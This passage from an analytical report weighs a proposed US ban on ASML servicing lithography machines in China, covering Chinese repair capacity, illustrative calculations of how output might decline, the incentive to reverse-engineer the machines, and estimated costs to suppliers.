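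| 275 wafers an hour | The machine's rated speed, which a working factory may not reach |
| 2.4 million passes a year for each machine | Assumes no downtime at all |
| Several million 7-nanometre wafers a year | An estimate that depends on the assumed passes |
| Specialised maintenance about every six months | Reported, without data on what happens if a factory skips it |
| Advanced production would degrade without servicing | A judgement, with no model behind it |

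Both documents also treat servicing as one part of a larger package. Fedasiuk and Torres would restrict sales and servicing together, which makes sense because new purchases could offset the effect of a servicing ban. If a ban reduced the working time of China's 343 machines by a fifth over a year, the loss would be equivalent to about 69 machines, fewer than China bought in 2024.

### Could Chinese engineers keep the machines running?

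ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a forum that other technicians would soon take over repairs if ASML's engineers left, according to Huxiu. He also argued that a ban would force Chinese factories to develop their own maintenance skills, which they would keep even if the policy later changed.

Fouquet has a financial interest in continuing the work, but he knows the machines better than the people proposing the ban. His first claim would be more convincing with details, because cleaning a machine or replacing a standard pump is very different from realigning the optics that print a 7-nanometre chip.

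Huxiu similarly reports that Chinese factories can do some daily maintenance themselves but depend heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, diagnose complicated faults, and repair or replace major parts. If ASML left, the factories' own engineers, stockpiled parts and outside service companies could keep some machines running, but this would get harder as parts wore out and software became outdated.

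Chinese factories would have several possible sources of help, although none is a complete substitute for ASML:

- **Their own engineers.** Some already do advanced work. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers have built tools that help older ASML machines make 7-nanometre chips.
- **Independent service companies.** Huxiu mentions Chinese firms with varying repair skills and an active market in second-hand machines and refurbished parts.
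- **Nikon and Canon.** Both Japanese companies know how to repair lithography machines, but the MATCH Act could restrict them too.
- **Dismantled machines.** A factory could take apart some of its machines to keep the others running.

Spare parts might be the tightest limit. ASML's machines, for example, use light sources from Cymer, an ASML company in California. A factory could train engineers to replace a worn component, but it would still have to obtain the component. Whether a ban would affect output after six months or after three years depends largely on Chinese stocks of such parts, and public information about those stocks is poor.

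China has had more success replacing other chipmaking machines than lithography machines. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that YMTC was buying more from the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech by 2024, but still relied on ASML and Lam Research for key machines. Wccftech's *China’s YMTC Fires Back at US Chip Restrictions with Three New Fabs* reports that Chinese suppliers provided more than half of the equipment for YMTC's newest factory. YMTC plans three new plants that would each process 100,000 wafers a month.

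McGuire said in late 2025 that a factory equipped only with Chinese machines could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. SMIC was already testing a Chinese-made immersion machine by September 2025, but one machine in testing is far from enough to replace a fleet of more than 300. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Global Times).

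### How quickly might output fall?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of what would happen at a real factory.

Suppose a factory has 20 immersion machines. Each prints 200 wafers an hour when it is working, and every finished wafer needs 100 passes. Before the ban, the machines are available 90 per cent of the time. Nothing else limits the factory's output, and it cannot buy more machines. Its annual output is:

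machines × wafers per hour × hours in a year × availability ÷ passes per wafer

That is 20 × 200 × 8,760 × 0.9 ÷ 100, or about 315,000 wafers a year.

Suppose the ban reduces availability by a constant percentage each year. The loss might be 5 per cent if Chinese engineers are nearly as good as ASML's, 20 per cent if they can handle routine faults but struggle with major ones, or 50 per cent or more if McGuire's stronger claim is right.

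| Yearly loss of availability | Wafers in year 1 | Wafers in year 2 | Wafers in year 3 | Year 3 compared with before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 300,000 | 285,000 | 270,000 | 86 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 252,000 | 202,000 | 161,000 | 51 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 158,000 | 79,000 | 39,000 | 12.5 per cent |

The results differ so much because small yearly losses compound. Without data on how often these machines fail and how well Chinese engineers can fix them, nobody can say which row is most accurate.

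The table also leaves out falling accuracy. A poorly adjusted machine may still print 200 wafers an hour, but more of the chips will be faulty. Suppose that in the middle case the share of working chips also falls from 40 per cent to 30 per cent by the third year. The factory would then process half as many wafers as before the ban but make only 38 per cent as many working chips.

Other things would soften the effect. A one-year stock of parts might delay the whole decline by a year. The factory might also have had spare lithography capacity. For example, if its etching machines had already limited it to 250,000 wafers a year, the middle case would cause no loss in the first year.

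Dismantling some machines for parts could help too. If the factory took apart four of its 20 machines and the parts kept the other 16 available 90 per cent of the time, it would make 252,000 wafers a year. In the middle case, that would be better than letting all 20 deteriorate from the second year onwards. It would work only until the factory ran out of the parts that fail most often.

### Would a ban help China copy the machines?

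@lithos_graphein argues that a ban would do more for Chinese toolmakers than for the United States. If ASML left, the local company Shanghai Aishengna could service about 350 immersion machines and take them apart to learn how they work. It could also get the performance data that the machines record, which even the factories running them cannot see. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, so a competitor could use it to learn how to build a similar machine.

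On this view, the United States does not need to hurry. As long as Chinese factories can buy and run some ASML machines, they have little reason to risk production on an unproven Chinese one. @lithos_graphein points out that even Nikon, whose immersion machines are as good as ASML's, has struggled to get them into advanced factories. Zhang reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has also warned that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology.

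The argument about incentives is stronger than the argument about access. Chinese companies already have the machines and could dismantle one today, but they would lose a valuable production machine and perhaps ASML's cooperation. Under a servicing ban, they would no longer have that cooperation to lose, and every factory would have a reason to share what it knew with local repair companies.

Having a machine to study would not solve the hardest manufacturing problems, though. A Chinese company could measure an ASML lens precisely and still be unable to make one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, also rejects the idea that continued sales would discourage Chinese competitors. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry, IO+ reported. China was trying to replace foreign equipment well before anyone proposed the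 MATCH Act, so a ban could at most speed up that effort.

Western governments could also lose the information that suppliers' staff pick up inside the factories. An engineer who visits twice a year may notice that somebody has moved a machine to an advanced production line or modified it to print finer patterns. This helps export controls only if the engineer reports it and a government acts on the report. ASML's engineers also improve the factory's output, so a government that allowed the visits to get information would also be helping China make more chips.

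### What would a ban cost the suppliers?

Most published estimates combine servicing with sales of new machines, which makes a servicing ban look more expensive than it would be on its own. Several come from investment analysts, who were estimating the risk to shareholders.

| Estimate for ASML | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Service revenue in China, as usually cited (IO+) |
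| 5 billion to 7 billion euros | Sales in China that the MATCH Act could threaten, according to Morningstar (ABC News) |
| 14 to 15 per cent of revenue, and 16 to 17 per cent of operating profit | A full ban on selling and servicing immersion machines in China, according to Bank of America (Huxiu) |
| Up to $9 billion | All Chinese sales at risk (IO+) |

Another IO+ article gave the same percentages as Bank of America but attributed them to Dassen and applied them to a ban on servicing alone. That is hard to reconcile with service revenue of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which would be only about 3 to 4 per cent of ASML's 2025 sales. Huxiu's description is therefore more plausible.

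ASML has also become less dependent on China, which it expects to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025, Zhang reports. But servicing is growing quickly. ASML earned 3.29 billion euros worldwide from managing installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, 68 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Huxiu. This income can continue for decades after a machine is sold.

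American toolmakers have already absorbed similar losses. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) estimated that the October 2022 controls would cost four of them between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent of their global revenue. S&P Global reported that Applied Materials alone expected to lose about $400 million in sales in the first quarter affected. Some of the business went to competitors. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue between 2022 and 2024 from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply.

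Chinese retaliation could add to the economic losses from a ban. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China to respond with its own restrictions or trade measures but still consider the ban worthwhile. IO+ reports that Beijing could further limit exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. That would hurt manufacturers with no connection to ASML, and estimates of ASML's lost sales do not include this harm.
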